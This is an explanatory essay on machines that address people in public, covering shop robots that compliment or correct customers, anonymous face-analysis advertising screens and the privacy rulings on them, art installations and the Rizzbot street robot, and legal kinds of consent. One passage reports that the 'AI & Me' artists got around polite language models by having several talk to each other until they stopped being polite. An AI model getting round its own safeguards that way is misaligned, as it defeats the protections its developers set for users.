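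Over 11 days this robot set off towards 196 customers and encouraged 96. It couldn't reach almost all of the others, the same failure Satake's team had met in the mall. When it suggested trying on a hat, about half of the people smiled, nodded or thanked it, and the other half ignored it. It misread what people were doing roughly 30 per cent of the time, and in one case a woman laughed and told it that she wasn't wearing a hat.

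Of the 42 groups the team interviewed, 28 liked the robot and only one disliked it. But when the interviewers asked whether it could prevent bad behaviour, 37 of 41 groups said yes, and 22 of those said it was because they felt watched. Two groups objected to any shop assistant, robot or human, talking to them uninvited.

The designers chose remarks that fitted what a customer was doing partly so that she would know the robot could see her. A compliment on her hat was therefore also a warning, and the robot gave it whether or not the hat suited her. Human shop workers do this too, and customers put up with it, but the workers do it for an employer. A considerate stranger who admires a hat has nothing to sell and isn't checking for thieves, so a robot doesn't meet that standard just by doing what staff already do.

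### Robots that correct people

A robot that tells someone off singles them out more sharply than one that compliments their hat, because everyone nearby learns that they have done something wrong. The football shop's robot told off people without masks, even if they were busy. Testers found "Please put on a mask" too harsh, so the team changed it to "Would you please put on a mask?" If the person refused, the robot repeated the request up to three times before giving up, and it asked again if it met them elsewhere in the shop.

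The robot corrected only four people, and three of the incidents ended with a mask in place. One father pulled his mask up from his chin and walked straight off, and it is unclear whether he minded. A small girl ignored the robot and left. A human operator had to confirm each case first, which was sensible because the software judged masks correctly for 87 per cent of the people it saw in the trial and 73 per cent of the time in a later test. Of the 30 customers who gave interviews, 27 approved of the robot correcting people, and some thought it would hurt less than a telling-off from a human because a robot has no feelings about them. However, none of the four people the robot corrected gave an interview, so the customers who did were imagining how it would feel.

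Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues (2024), in *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, used a different model, the security guard, for a robot that kept order in a queue at a children's event. They interviewed three professional guards, copied the way one of them led visitors to the end of the line, and dressed the robot in a guard's uniform. Over ten days it dealt with 2,486 visitors, and people complied in 52 of the 54 incidents where it corrected them. Most had made an honest mistake about where to stand. Parents may also have wanted to set an example, and in Japan, where guards are unarmed and often help customers, people are used to doing what a guard asks. The team managed to interview only a few of the people the robot had corrected. Most were positive, but according to Edirisinghe's thesis, some people felt intimidated or embarrassed.

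Considerate manners can also make a correction less effective. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe an earlier robot, built by Mizumaru and colleagues, that approached pedestrians who were using their phones while walking. More pedestrians complied when it approached like a security guard than when it approached in a friendly way. In an experiment by Schneider and colleagues, people dismissed a robot's reprimands because its technology seemed immature, and the researchers devised a strategy to make it harder to ignore. An operator who mainly wants compliance will find this work more useful than advice on being polite.

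The considerate stranger is a doubtful model for these robots. A stranger may mention that the queue starts further back, but usually doesn't insist. A guard may insist, because an employer has given them the job and people know whom to complain to. A uniform makes a robot look as if it has that authority, but doesn't settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Edirisinghe thinks somebody should compensate a person whom the robot wrongly accuses in front of a queue, but leaves open whether that should be the developer, the employer or someone else.

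## The view that tailoring to anonymous passers-by does no harm

On this view, a screen in a station hall may analyse everyone who passes and tailor its content to them, as long as it doesn't identify them. It might classify a commuter as a woman of about forty and replace an advertisement for trainers with one for walking holidays. People who hold this view argue that this does her no harm, because the screen doesn't have her name, keeps no picture of her and wouldn't recognise her the next day.

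Companies that equip advertising screens have argued this way for about twenty years. They sell *audience measurement*, which means using cameras to count and classify the people in front of a screen without identifying them. The owner of a screen in a shopping centre can't count clicks as a website can, and so needs another way to show advertisers that anyone looked. Plumerai (2022), which supplies software for finding people in video, reports that the measurement company Quividi has over 600 customers, who analyse billions of shoppers every month across tens of thousands of screens. That total must count many people more than once, because Quividi's system can't tell whether it has seen someone before.

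### What the industry promises

Quividi's *Privacy is the architecture* bases the argument on how the equipment works, because a company can break a promise not to misuse data but can't leak data its system never creates. A small computer at the screen analyses the video as it arrives. Quividi says the computer holds each frame in memory for 60 to 200 milliseconds, then discards it without saving it or sending it anywhere. The computer passes on only a record of somebody's presence, how long they stayed and looked, and their estimated age and gender. Customers can leave out the age and gender estimates, or replace the camera with a laser or radar sensor that never forms a picture.

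The company also distinguishes face *detection*, which determines whether a picture contains a face, from face *recognition*, which determines whose face it is. Its software only detects faces and makes no numerical description of a face that somebody could later match to another picture. ePrivacy, a German certification firm, audited the system and awarded it a privacy seal.

Defenders of tailoring add that a relevant message is better than an irrelevant one. Most people in the Münster study of display blindness ignored the screens in shops because they expected nothing that would interest them. If a screen could tell teenagers from pensioners, it could at least avoid showing each group holidays meant for the other. Nobody thinks a shop assistant needs a customer's permission to look at him, though the assistant also notices at a glance that he is an elderly man, steers him accordingly,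 and will remember him for much longer than 200 milliseconds.

The relevance argument is weaker than the privacy argument. Age and gender reveal fairly little about what a particular person wants, so the screen can only show the commuter what advertisers believe women of forty like. The advertiser gains if this targeting works slightly better than chance, but she may notice no improvement.

### From a video frame to an advertisement

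The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) gives an unusually detailed public account of such a system. The touch-screen maps in the Canadian company's shopping malls had cameras behind their protective glass. The investigators took data from one of the maps and obtained the supplier's database, so they didn't have to rely on the company's description.

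The software drew a box around every face it found in each frame and copied the picture inside. It then measured each face and turned the measurements into a list of numbers, which let it tell apart the people in view and follow each of them from moment to moment. It gave each face a random identifying number, and a new one if the person left and came back.

The software then estimated how likely the face was to belong to each of eight age groups. It gave one visitor a 54 per cent probability of being in the group aged 38 to 43 and a 33 per cent probability of being in the group aged 48 to 53. It also gave a 90 per cent probability that a visitor was male. The age groups had gaps between them. The last three were 38 to 43, 48 to 53 and 60 to 100, so the software had to put a visitor of 45 in the wrong group, however well it analysed his face.

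The maps were used only for measurement. To tailor content, a screen also needs a rule that links the estimates to what it plays, such as showing a certain film when the most likely age group is 15 to 20. Altum Retail's *People Face Analytics* offers customers the ability to "Target by audience demographics and emotion". It can also divide campaigns by hour and site, which requires only past totals. For example, a screen that shows toys on Saturday mornings because families usually come then is not reacting to any particular person.

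The rule also has to cover cases where several people are in view. The screen singles out no one if it suits its content to the majority of a crowd, but if it changes when one person stands in front of it, it has singled her out even without addressing her, and people nearby may notice.

### Harm without a name

Even if the commuter is anonymous in the operator's files, the people standing next to her can see her face and may recognize her from work.

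*Dark Patterns in Proxemic Interactions* (Greenberg, Boring and colleagues, 2014) describes a bus stop in Rotterdam where a health-club chain built a weight sensor into the bench and displayed each sitter's weight on the shelter wall, apparently to motivate people to join. The display needed no camera or name, and it could have deleted each reading as soon as the person stood up. Commuters still had to either sit beside a public display of their weight or get up.

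A *dark pattern* is an interface that tricks people into doing things that are not in their interest. Greenberg and colleagues apply the idea to systems that respond to where people stand, how they move and which way they face. They also include designs that cause trouble unintentionally, because the same design can be a deliberate trick or a mistake, depending on what the designer meant. They drew their eight patterns from products, research prototypes and films, and some are predictions. The paper therefore shows how such systems can go wrong, but not how often they do.

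They call the Rotterdam pattern *making personal information public*. A screen that only changes its advertisements can do the same thing less obviously. If it switches to an advertisement for hearing aids whenever one man walks up, everyone who sees the switch learns how the system classified him. A wrong guess may embarrass him as much as a right one, and he has no polite way to correct it.

Another pattern is the *captive audience*, in which a system waits until someone can't leave without giving up what they came for. One company made public washroom mirrors that filled with a six-second advertisement when a person stepped up. Some cash machines show advertisements while customers wait for their money or card. Greenberg and colleagues point out that people opt in to such systems merely by walking into a space, and can often opt out only by leaving it. A commuter who objects to the station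 screen may have no other route to her platform. Ignoring the machine may not help either. An early version of a bookselling display flashed and shouted at passers-by, and became more insistent the more they ignored it.

In *disguised data collection*, a system gathers information for one service and uses it for something else without consent. For example, a Japanese vending machine showed only general advertisements, chosen by season, time of day and temperature, until a customer came close. It then displayed its drinks, used a camera to estimate the customer's age and gender, offered drinks to match and sent the data to the company. Customers therefore had to give the camera a good view of them to find out what the machine sold. Greenberg and colleagues worry that such a machine could also charge some groups more. A customer would have trouble discovering this because she sees only her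 own screen.

World Privacy Forum's *One-Way-Mirror Society* describes the same difficulty in an American food shop whose screens sorted people by gender. Shoppers could learn about this from a YouTube video about computer chips, but hardly from the shop itself. The comparison with a shop assistant fails here because a customer can see the assistant looking at him. He can look back, say that he is buying for his daughter, or go to a different counter, whereas a camera behind glass gives him nothing to respond to.

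Defenders can answer these examples one at a time: they can keep weight and illness off public screens, stay out of washrooms and put up clear notices. *The dark patterns of proxemic sensing* (Boring, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) makes similar recommendations. Such systems should respect people's sense of whose space they are in, let them take part or decline without effort, and benefit them as well as the advertiser. An operator who accepts these conditions may have a defensible screen, but has given up the original claim that anonymity alone is enough.

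### What European law permits

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A picture can still be covered even if it is deleted quickly. Quividi tells its customers that most European data protection authorities consider the images its software processes to be personal data, even though the statistics it produces are anonymous.

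An operator therefore needs a legal ground for using the camera. Quividi recommends *legitimate interest*, which allows a business to process personal data without consent if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its reasons. It advises customers to assess the privacy risks beforehand and to put a prominent sticker, with a link to fuller information, on each screen or at the entrance. EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a summary by the board of European data protection authorities, also names legitimate interest as a likely ground for video surveillance, but warns that people who are comfortable with security cameras may not expect anyone to use the pictures for marketing.

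Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. They also apply to biometric data, such as measurements of a face, when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. The law forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The board's longer guidelines of 2020 give the example of a shop owner who tailors advertisements to customers' age and gender. The stricter rules do not apply if the system only classifies people and builds no template for identifying them, but they apply from the start if the owner wants to recognise a customer at another screen so that the advertisement can continue. The law therefore largely follows the industry's distinction between detecting people and recognising them.

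The EU's AI Act adds rules that apply even when a system doesn't identify anyone. It defines *biometric categorisation* as sorting people into groups by data about their bodies, such as facial features. Three of its bans, which have applied since February 2025, could affect a screen in a public space.

The Act forbids systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Showing an eight-year-old a toy would probably not meet that description, but picking out people who look old and confused and talking them into an expensive loan might well.

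It also bans using someone's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and gender, the two traits that audience measurement companies most often estimate, are not on this list.

The ban on inferring emotions from the face or body covers only workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The commuter in the station hall is in neither, so an operator may lawfully use a screen that infers from her face that she is in a bad mood, if it meets the other requirements. The woman selling coffee beside the screen is at work, so the operator would be wise not to have the system analyse her face. Detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system infers an emotion from it.

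Operators must also tell people that they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The European Commission confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, includes a system that groups visitors by age among its examples, so the duty covers anonymous classification. People must receive the notice no later than their first exposure. A camera can classify someone from several metres away, before she can read a small sticker on the frame, so a sign at the entrance to the hall would be safer. If the machine talks to her, she must also be told that she is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

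An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force in July 2026 and left these rules in place. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Its only change to the article on informing people concerns codes of practice for labelling AI-generated content, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

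The amendment did delay some other protections. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's guidelines treat emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as *high-risk* wherever they are not banned. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, those requirements now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, an operator in the EU may use an age-guessing screen without meeting them, though the duties on notice and data protection already apply.

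### Shopping malls, metro doors and vending machines

Three cases outside Europe show how the anonymity argument has fared when somebody checked it.

Cadillac Fairview, the owner of the Canadian malls, ran its cameras in 12 of them from the end of May to the end of July 2018. The public found out when someone photographed a Calgary mall map displaying the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" and posted the picture on Reddit. The company said the system was anonymous, could not recognise faces and kept only estimates of age and gender.

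The investigators found 5,061,324 numerical descriptions of faces in the supplier's database, stored with the time and place of each detection. They came from an unknown number of people, so the common claim that the company collected data on five million shoppers overstates what is known. The supplier couldn't explain why it had kept identifying numbers attached to the descriptions, and the person who wrote the code had left. In a report commissioned by the company, a professor of engineering concluded that the stored estimates were anonymous. But he had worked from parts of the code and papers supplied by the company's lawyers, and his report mentioned a face-recognition program.

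The privacy commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used the data to identify shoppers. They still ruled that the company had collected personal information by taking the pictures, even though each picture was kept for only milliseconds, and that the numerical descriptions were sensitive biometric information. They concluded that the company should have obtained express consent. It had relied on a passage in the middle of a 5,000-word privacy policy, while the stickers on the doors mentioned only safety and security. When an investigator asked for the policy at a guest services desk, the employee was confused.

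Cadillac Fairview rejected the findings, but it had already switched off the system, and it deleted the data it didn't need for legal purposes. It refused to promise to ask for express consent if it ever started again. Warburton (2020) reported for Reuters that the company received no financial penalty.

In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, installed platform doors with advertising panels and cameras. Access Now, a digital rights group, says the doors inferred passengers' emotion, gender and age. Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, sued, and Access Now says the eventual ruling protects about 350,000 passengers. According to the judgment published by Idec, ViaQuatro's defence was very like Quividi's. The company argued that the doors detected faces without recognising them, stored no images and produced only statistics.

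The court did not accept that this made consent unnecessary. It required passengers' consent for any software that recognises or detects faces, and ordered the company to stop, as Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) explains. ViaQuatro appealed and lost again in May 2023, and the court raised the damages from 100,000 to 500,000 reais, Idec reports. An expert opinion from Access Now had also argued that sorting people by gender harms trans and non-binary passengers, and deleting the picture afterwards can't undo that harm.

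The University of Waterloo had 29 snack machines installed on its campus in December 2023. Two months later, one broke down and displayed an error message containing "FacialRecognition.App". *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes an investigation that followed complaints from students. The machines counted people walking past and estimated the age and gender of those who came close. When someone bought a snack, the machine uploaded the time, the estimates and the number of people in front of it.

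The university had not known about any of this. It had hired a vending company, which got the machines from the food company Mars. Invenda made the machines for Mars and installed face-detection software from another firm. The university gave investigators the wrong name for the software firm, and the commissioner's office had to revise its report.

Unlike the mall maps, these machines seem to have worked as the industry promises. The investigation found no evidence that anyone kept or used personal information beyond briefly capturing faces, but it still found a privacy breach. The Ontario law that covers universities lets an institution collect personal information only if a statute authorises it, law enforcement needs it, or it is necessary for a lawful activity. Knowing a customer's age might help a company sell crisps, but it wasn't necessary because the machine could sell them without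 it. The university also hadn't posted a notice. It had the software disabled in February 2024 and the machines removed in March, and the commissioner's office told the university to examine such technology properly before buying it.

The Waterloo finding weakens the anonymity argument more than the Cadillac Fairview one does. The mall company's main failing was that it kept data it said it did not keep, which a more careful company could avoid. The vending machines were unlawful even if they worked as the supplier described. But a public university faces a stricter legal test than a mall or advertising company would in many places.

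In both Canadian cases, people learned about the cameras because a screen displayed words that its owners had not meant them to see. An operator whose software never malfunctions may go undiscovered for years. It is also hard to sue over cameras that nobody noticed. In 2025 the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to let shoppers bring a class action against Cadillac Fairview. According to the Ontario commissioner, one reason was that there was no evidence of how people could show they had looked at one of the maps in the relevant months. The court also could not use the privacy commissioners' report as proof that its contents were true, which left the company's expert testimony that nobody could be identified from the stored numbers. The court did not decide whether the cameras had been lawful.

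Illinois gives people more power to sue but restricts anonymous systems less. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), however, a federal appeals court held that numerical "face signatures" fell outside the Act because they could not identify anyone. A screen that estimates age without building a template would probably fall outside it too.

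### Tailoring that remains lawful

Most of what the advertising industry wants to do is still lawful in the EU if the operator has a valid ground under data protection law and tells people about it. The table shows the general position in December 2026.

| What the screen does | Position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Changes with the hour, the weather or a radar count of people | Generally lawful without consent or a notice about biometric categorisation |
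| Chooses content by estimated age or gender | Lawful with a valid data protection ground and notice by first exposure |
| Chooses content by an emotion inferred from the face | Lawful for travellers on the same conditions, but generally banned for people at work |
| Recognises someone from an earlier visit by their face | Needs explicit consent or another narrow exception |
| Infers race, religion or sexual orientation from the face | Banned |
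| Exploits age, disability or poverty in a way likely to cause significant harm | Banned |

Operators in the Canadian malls and the São Paulo metro needed consent to estimate people's age or gender from their faces, even though they were not trying to identify anyone. An operator who wants one design for all these places could let people press a button to say what they are looking for. This would also give the operator more information about commuters than their faces do.

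These rules mostly cover what a machine reads from a person's body and what happens to the data, and much less how it treats that person in front of others. A screen must give notice of biometric categorisation if it silently changes an advertisement because someone looks about sixty. If it loudly mocks a man's hat without inferring anything from his face or body, it does not have to give that notice, though he may well mind the mockery more than a changed advertisement. It must still comply with data protection law and tell him that he is dealing with an AI.

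## The view that art and comedy may address people without asking

On this view, the installation in the station hall may tease the commuter about her red coat and her bad morning without asking first, as long as people can tell it is art or comedy. Its defenders say performers have always had more licence than strangers, so the installation doesn't have to talk as a considerate stranger would. They also say asking permission would spoil the effect, because nobody can be surprised by something they have just agreed to.

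Benford, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2012), in *Uncomfortable Interactions*, defend making people uncomfortable on purpose. They had worked with artists for years, and people often questioned them about how dark the results were. They argue that brief discomfort can be worthwhile for its effects. Fear is part of the fun of a rollercoaster, and an unpleasant experience can make people take a grim subject seriously. Going through something uncomfortable together, or watching a friend go through it, may also make people feel closer.

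Teasing by a machine could do all of this. It might also give people a more vivid sense of how machines see them than a sticker about facial analysis would. And many people enjoy being teased.

### Works that picked out passers-by

In 1997 the artist Susan Collins projected an animated mouth onto a pavement. According to Rhizome's *In Conversation*, an entry in an archive of digital art, internet users watched the street through a surveillance camera and typed messages, which loudspeakers played to passers-by as speech. A concealed microphone picked up the replies, and the work's website streamed them live. Passers-by could answer or walk on, but they couldn't see who was talking and had no obvious way of knowing that people online were watching them.

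Marie Sester's installation ACCESS also followed people. According to Sester's *ACCESS, 2003*, web users chose someone in a public place, and a robotic spotlight tracked that person while a narrow beam of sound played to them alone. Ars Electronica's *ACCESS* (2003) describes the sound as personal messages whispered in the target's ear. The light could also start by itself when someone walked through the area, and We Make Money Not Art reports that in either case the target could not escape it. Targets didn't know who was following them or why, or that nobody else could hear the sound, so to bystanders they must have seemed to be reacting to nothing.

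Sester wanted people to think about surveillance and celebrity, and left open whether the experience was frightening or fun. It was probably more fun for the people at their computers. An announcement that emma reposted in *access project* invited them to "Find someone you want to nail".

In Rafael Lozano-Hemmer's *Subtitled Public*, an infrared system tracks visitors in an empty exhibition room and projects a verb onto each of them, chosen at random from a list. Lozano-Hemmer explains that the word appears at chest height, where its wearer can hardly read it, so visitors read each other's. They can get rid of a word only by touching someone else, which makes the two people swap words. He meant the random labels as a comment on how arbitrary computerised surveillance can be. The discomfort is mutual, because everyone who reads a label is also wearing one.

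These accounts come from the artists, their venues and sympathetic writers, so they are reliable about what the works did to people but not about how people reacted.

### A booth that judges people by their looks

Reactions are better documented for *AI & Me*, an installation by Daniela Nedovescu and Octavian Mot, two filmmakers who work as the duo mots. Its centrepiece is a booth called The Confessional, where a visitor sits in front of a camera and an old tube monitor. An AI model then works through 30 to 40 questions about the visitor. *What we learned from making "AI & Me"* gives examples ranging from the person's hair colour to "Is this person a criminal?" The model must answer every one from the picture alone.

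The answers go to language models trained to be polite. The artists get around this by having several models talk to each other until they stop being polite. The monitor then displays the visitor's estimated age and gender, a blunt description, a horoscope-like prediction and some advice, followed by an AI-generated picture of the visitor. A red light then signals them to leave. If the system rates someone highly enough, monitors outside the booth show more AI-generated portraits of them.

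For *Getting Roasted by Unfiltered "AI & Me" Photo Booth Installation*, Bye interviewed the artists in Amsterdam in November 2024, after trying the booth twice. Both times it called him an awkward nerd, which made him chuckle, and it estimated his age as about 39 when he was 48. In their paper, written after the first three showings, the artists reported that more than 2,000 people had tried the booth, and LBBOnline reported over 4,000 in 2024. By the tenth exhibition, in Amsterdam, Nedovescu estimated over 10,000 and Mot over 15,000, though Mot added that it might be 20,000 or 30,000.

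For the first exhibition, in Germany, they prepared consent forms. Mot told Bye that they wanted to inform people about what would happen to their data, not to collect signatures. They threw the forms away after an hour because visitors didn't seem to care. People queued 10 to 20 minutes for a turn. Mot says he sincerely tried to talk them out of it by warning that the verdict might be offensive, but the warning made them keener.

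This shows that plenty of people want a machine to judge them, but it doesn't show that they didn't care about their data. According to the artists' paper, most visitors never read the notice that the machine was processing their image, so they can't be said to have accepted it. Some visitors were offended afterwards and asked the organisers to make sure their data was removed.

Mot recalls that the machine's verdicts made others extremely sad. He also noticed that some visitors, mostly women, went back in after a remark about their weight or age and took off a jacket or let down their hair, hoping for a kinder answer, but it made no difference. One woman in Mannheim read that she had a sad face and that darkness was coming out of her. She laughed at first, so an operator who judged the booth by visitors' laughter would have counted her as a success. She then felt sick, because she recognised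 herself and felt that the machine had invaded her personal space.

The booth only partly supports the claim that such encounters show people how machines see them. A companion piece, "Profiled by AI", displays the questions and the model's answers, so visitors can see how little the verdict is based on. But the artists wrote the questions and worked hard to make the models rude, so what visitors see also reflects the artists' choices. Some visitors also trusted the machine more than it deserved. Mot noticed that even people who reject horoscopes searched their memories for whatever it said had happened to them at work the previous week.

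Still, these visitors all chose to enter a booth and sit down. The artists admit only adults and warn people about it. The commuter walking through the station hall to her train has not chosen to take part in anything.

### The robot that roasted people in the street

Rizzbot, a robot named after a slang word for charisma, addressed people without waiting for them to sit down. It is a Unitree G1 in a cowboy hat, a silver chain and trainers, and its TikTok account began posting on 28 June 2025. That summer the robot appeared in Austin, West Hollywood and New York.

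Much of what Rizzbot said was about how people looked. Good's *The "Rizzbot" keeps going viral interacting with humans on city streets* quotes it telling a man that his "sleeveless plaid shirt is straight bangin'", before it moved on to his build and his watch. PinkNews' *'Gay' robot wearing cowboy hat and Pride gear spotted on the streets* reports that it also based insults on people's appearance and asked one onlooker whether it could take them out for dinner. The insults quoted in the press are cruder and could have been aimed at anybody. In September 2025 it went up to two women, told them to "shut up" and walked off to a Dr Dre track. The video passed 31 million views, according to *Viral TikTok robot 'Rizzbot' throws punches at people and roasts them*.

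It is still unclear how much of this a human did. Complex's *What is Rizzbot?*, which includes an interview with Kyle Morgenstein, a doctoral student in Austin whose laboratory had taught the robot to dance, reports that it is "not autonomous at all". A man with a controller is always nearby, though he tries to keep out of the way. Liberman (2025), in *Neighborhood PR Bots*, concluded that a human teleoperator must be managing the conversations because the remarks fitted the people they were aimed at so accurately. However, Good reports that a language model supplies the robot's speech.

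These accounts are compatible if a person picks the target and a model writes the joke. Creative Collaboration's *TikTok robot star Rizzbot gave me the middle finger* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, offers a similar guess after a conversation with Malte Jung, who studies robots at Cornell University. Someone would trigger the robot, which would then photograph the person in front of it, use a language model to write a roast or a flirtatious remark, and read it out in a synthetic voice. The owner, an anonymous YouTuber, has not made clear whether this is correct. If the guess is right, a human decided to single out those two women and can't blame the software for that decision.

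In the robot's best-known encounter, during a 2025 livestream, it teased Darren Watkins, an influencer known as IShowSpeed, who punched it and put it in a headlock. Social Robotics, the company behind Rizzbot, sued him for a million dollars and argued that he had damaged the robot without the owner's "implied consent". GDN Online reports that, according to the complaint itself, the robot had insulted him and made an obscene gesture before he punched it. The company's lawyer told FOX 7 Austin, in *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed*, that the robot was a total loss, but that Rizzbot was working again and had appeared on Jimmy Fallon's show. The police investigation was still open then.

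Humanoid robots have kept stopping people in the street since then. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026) reports that one stopped pedestrians in Manhattan in October 2026, and Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026) reports that another walked down Fifth Avenue on 3 December.

### Entering and being picked

Benford and colleagues offer two main justifications for art that makes a participant uncomfortable. She may be glad of it later, or she may have exercised her right to choose discomfort. They add that the same respect for individual choice rules out imposing discomfort on people against their will.

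Benford and colleagues don't require a consent form. An advertisement, a ticket or the look of a place can tell people what kind of experience they are agreeing to, even if the details stay secret. The Confessional roughly meets this standard, although friends in the queue can pressure someone who would rather not go in, a risk Benford and colleagues also warn about. The two women Rizzbot told to shut up had neither a ticket nor any warning.

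A defender of Rizzbot can argue that most targets were glad afterward that it happened. Good found people laughing along in nearly every clip, and some of them surely enjoyed it. But these are only the clips that people chose to post. The operator also has to decide before knowing whether a particular woman will laugh, and he risks spoiling her morning if she doesn't.

How an uncomfortable moment ends matters too. Benford and colleagues recommend building up to it, keeping it short, and then giving people time to recover and talk it over. In one of their examples, Blast Theory's artwork Ulrike and Eamon Compliant, participants walk through a city taking phone calls in the role of one of two real terrorists, then face an interview about political violence. This is much harsher than a joke about a coat, but participants receive a briefing and can drop out along the way. Those who refuse the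 last stage do get a call expressing disappointment. A robot that insults a pedestrian and then walks off gives that person no preparation, no way to drop out, and no chance to talk it over afterwards.

Some art would be weaker if it waited for volunteers. A roast booth would lose little by asking first, because people can agree to a roast without knowing what the joke will be. ACCESS would lose its point, since it is about being followed by a spotlight for no reason the target can discover, and a volunteer would know the reason. The setting can partly make up for not asking. ACCESS is in the collection of ZKM, a media art museum in Karlsruhe, where visitors can expect to meet something odd. The same spotlight in the station hall would fall on people who have only come for a train.

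### A private joke and a crowd

Teasing between friends works partly because each knows what will hurt the other. Nedovescu told Bye that visitors often came to the booth in groups and laughed together. Visitors could ask people not to watch, and the least censored picture was meant for the visitor alone. A remark in the station hall reaches dozens of strangers before the commuter knows it is coming.

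It helps if the people watching also take a turn at being watched. In Subtitled Public, everyone who looks at other people's labels wears one too. Benford and colleagues built a fairground ride on the same principle. Each participant put on a gas mask and watched a stranger on a swing, then rode the swing while somebody else controlled it by breathing, and finally controlled it for the next rider. Rizzbot's crowd doesn't have to take a turn, though the robot might pick one of them next.

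Jung compares Rizzbot to street performance with a hand puppet, noting that hand puppets are often snarky. The comparison is fair, and probably the best defence of the robot. But a puppeteer stands behind the puppet, where the target can see him. She can answer back or complain to him, and he can see from her face that he should stop. Rizzbot's controller keeps out of sight, so the target is left arguing with a machine in front of a crowd. Jung himself noticed the change in roles, saying "Now the robot gets to abuse people" after remarking that people have often abused robots.

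### A passing remark and a published video

Posting a video of the encounter can do more harm than the encounter itself, as with the men who film women through smart glasses. According to Good, individual videos on the official Rizzbot account had up to 54 million views, and passers-by also posted their own recordings.

Benford and colleagues allow artists to intrude on people's privacy within what they call the performance frame, which includes only people who have been properly introduced to the work and know they are part of it. In Ulrike and Eamon Compliant, participants may watch the next person's interview through a one-way mirror, just after sitting in the same chair themselves. But if a recording goes out to people outside the frame, the artists should generally get more explicit consent. By this standard, even the gentle mouth on the pavement went too far, because it used a concealed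 microphone to stream passers-by to the internet. The case of the two men in Cologne who allegedly livestreamed their robot touching a girl is far worse.

Rizzbot's encounters are largely meant to produce video. Social Robotics claims losses in its lawsuit that include missed appearances and, according to NDTV's *YouTuber IShowSpeed Sued For Allegedly Causing "Significant Damages" To Viral Humanoid Rizzbot*, a decline in viewership. A company that makes money from its audience has a motive to choose the targets who will react most strongly. It is unclear whether anyone asked the two women before their encounter went online.

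By the time an operator has a video to upload, the surprise is over, so asking the person in it for permission can't spoil the surprise. The operator loses only the clips that people refuse to let him use.

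## Whether a passer-by can consent

Once the screen in the station hall has spoken to the commuter in the red coat, its operator can easily ask whether she minds appearing in a video. The four views first differ on whether he needs her agreement before the screen speaks. People who want machines to wait say that she must first show she is willing. On the considerate-stranger view, it is enough that she would probably say yes if asked. Those who rely on anonymity see little for her to agree to, since the screen doesn't identify her. Defenders of art and comedy mostly expect her to be glad afterwards.

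These positions rest on different ideas of consent, and lawyers have names for most of them. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies to robots five kinds of consent from American tort law, under which people sue over wrongs done to them. The paper uses the law as a guide to ordinary manners, and the law can be little more than that here because greeting a stranger is not a tort.

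### Five kinds of consent

*Actual consent* is a person's own willingness to let something happen. It is *express* if she puts it into words, as when a diner tells a waiter, "You may take my plate." It is *inferred* if her conduct shows it. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons gives the example of a magician who asks for a volunteer. A man raises his hand, walks up to the stage and steps into the box, so the magician doesn't need to ask whether he agrees to be shut in.

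*Apparent consent* occurs when a person is unwilling but someone else reasonably believes that she is willing. For example, a man at a business meeting shakes a woman's hand before she can react, unaware that she objects to being touched. He is not at fault, because people at such meetings generally accept handshakes. In Simons's view he has still wronged her, and he can't rely on the custom again once she has told him that she objects.

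*Presumed consent* applies when someone knows that another person has not agreed but reasonably believes she would if asked, as when a man who needs directions taps a woman on the shoulder at a street corner. Sarathy and colleagues add that he needs a justification, such as the contact being minor and customary.

*Constructive consent* treats a person as having agreed even though she has said no. For example, it would treat a driver as having agreed to wait at the scene of an accident when a police officer keeps her there, even though she demands to turn round and leave. Many lawyers dislike this category. The commentary in a 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, advises courts not to use it. LexBlog (2026) reproduces the abstract of a newer article in which Simons says it should be "jettisoned entirely". If the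 officer is right to keep the driver there, it is because leaving would be dangerous, whether or not the law treats her as having agreed.

*Reluctant consent* is about how willingly a person goes along with something. A taxi driver goes through a part of town that his passenger associates with a past trauma, and she says nothing. He might have a legal defence, but a decent driver who saw her close her eyes would offer to go another way. Sarathy and colleagues doubt that she has consented at all, but Simons counts some reluctant agreement as actual consent, such as when a host invites a bore to dinner out of duty and hopes he will decline.

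### From a greeting to a recording

The commuter is walking to her train and hasn't looked at the screen. She has said and done nothing to suggest she wants to talk, so there is no actual consent. Custom alone can establish apparent consent, as it does for a handshake, but screens don't customarily greet individual travellers, so the only kind left to consider is presumed consent.

Simons's test for presumed consent has two parts. The speaker must be justified in going ahead without asking, and must have no reason to think that this person would refuse. A quiet "good morning" from a screen meets the test fairly well, because it is short, the passer-by can ignore it, and asking whether she wants to hear it would interrupt her just as much. But the screen has a weaker reason to interrupt her than a man on a street corner who needs directions, because its greeting is only meant to get her attention.

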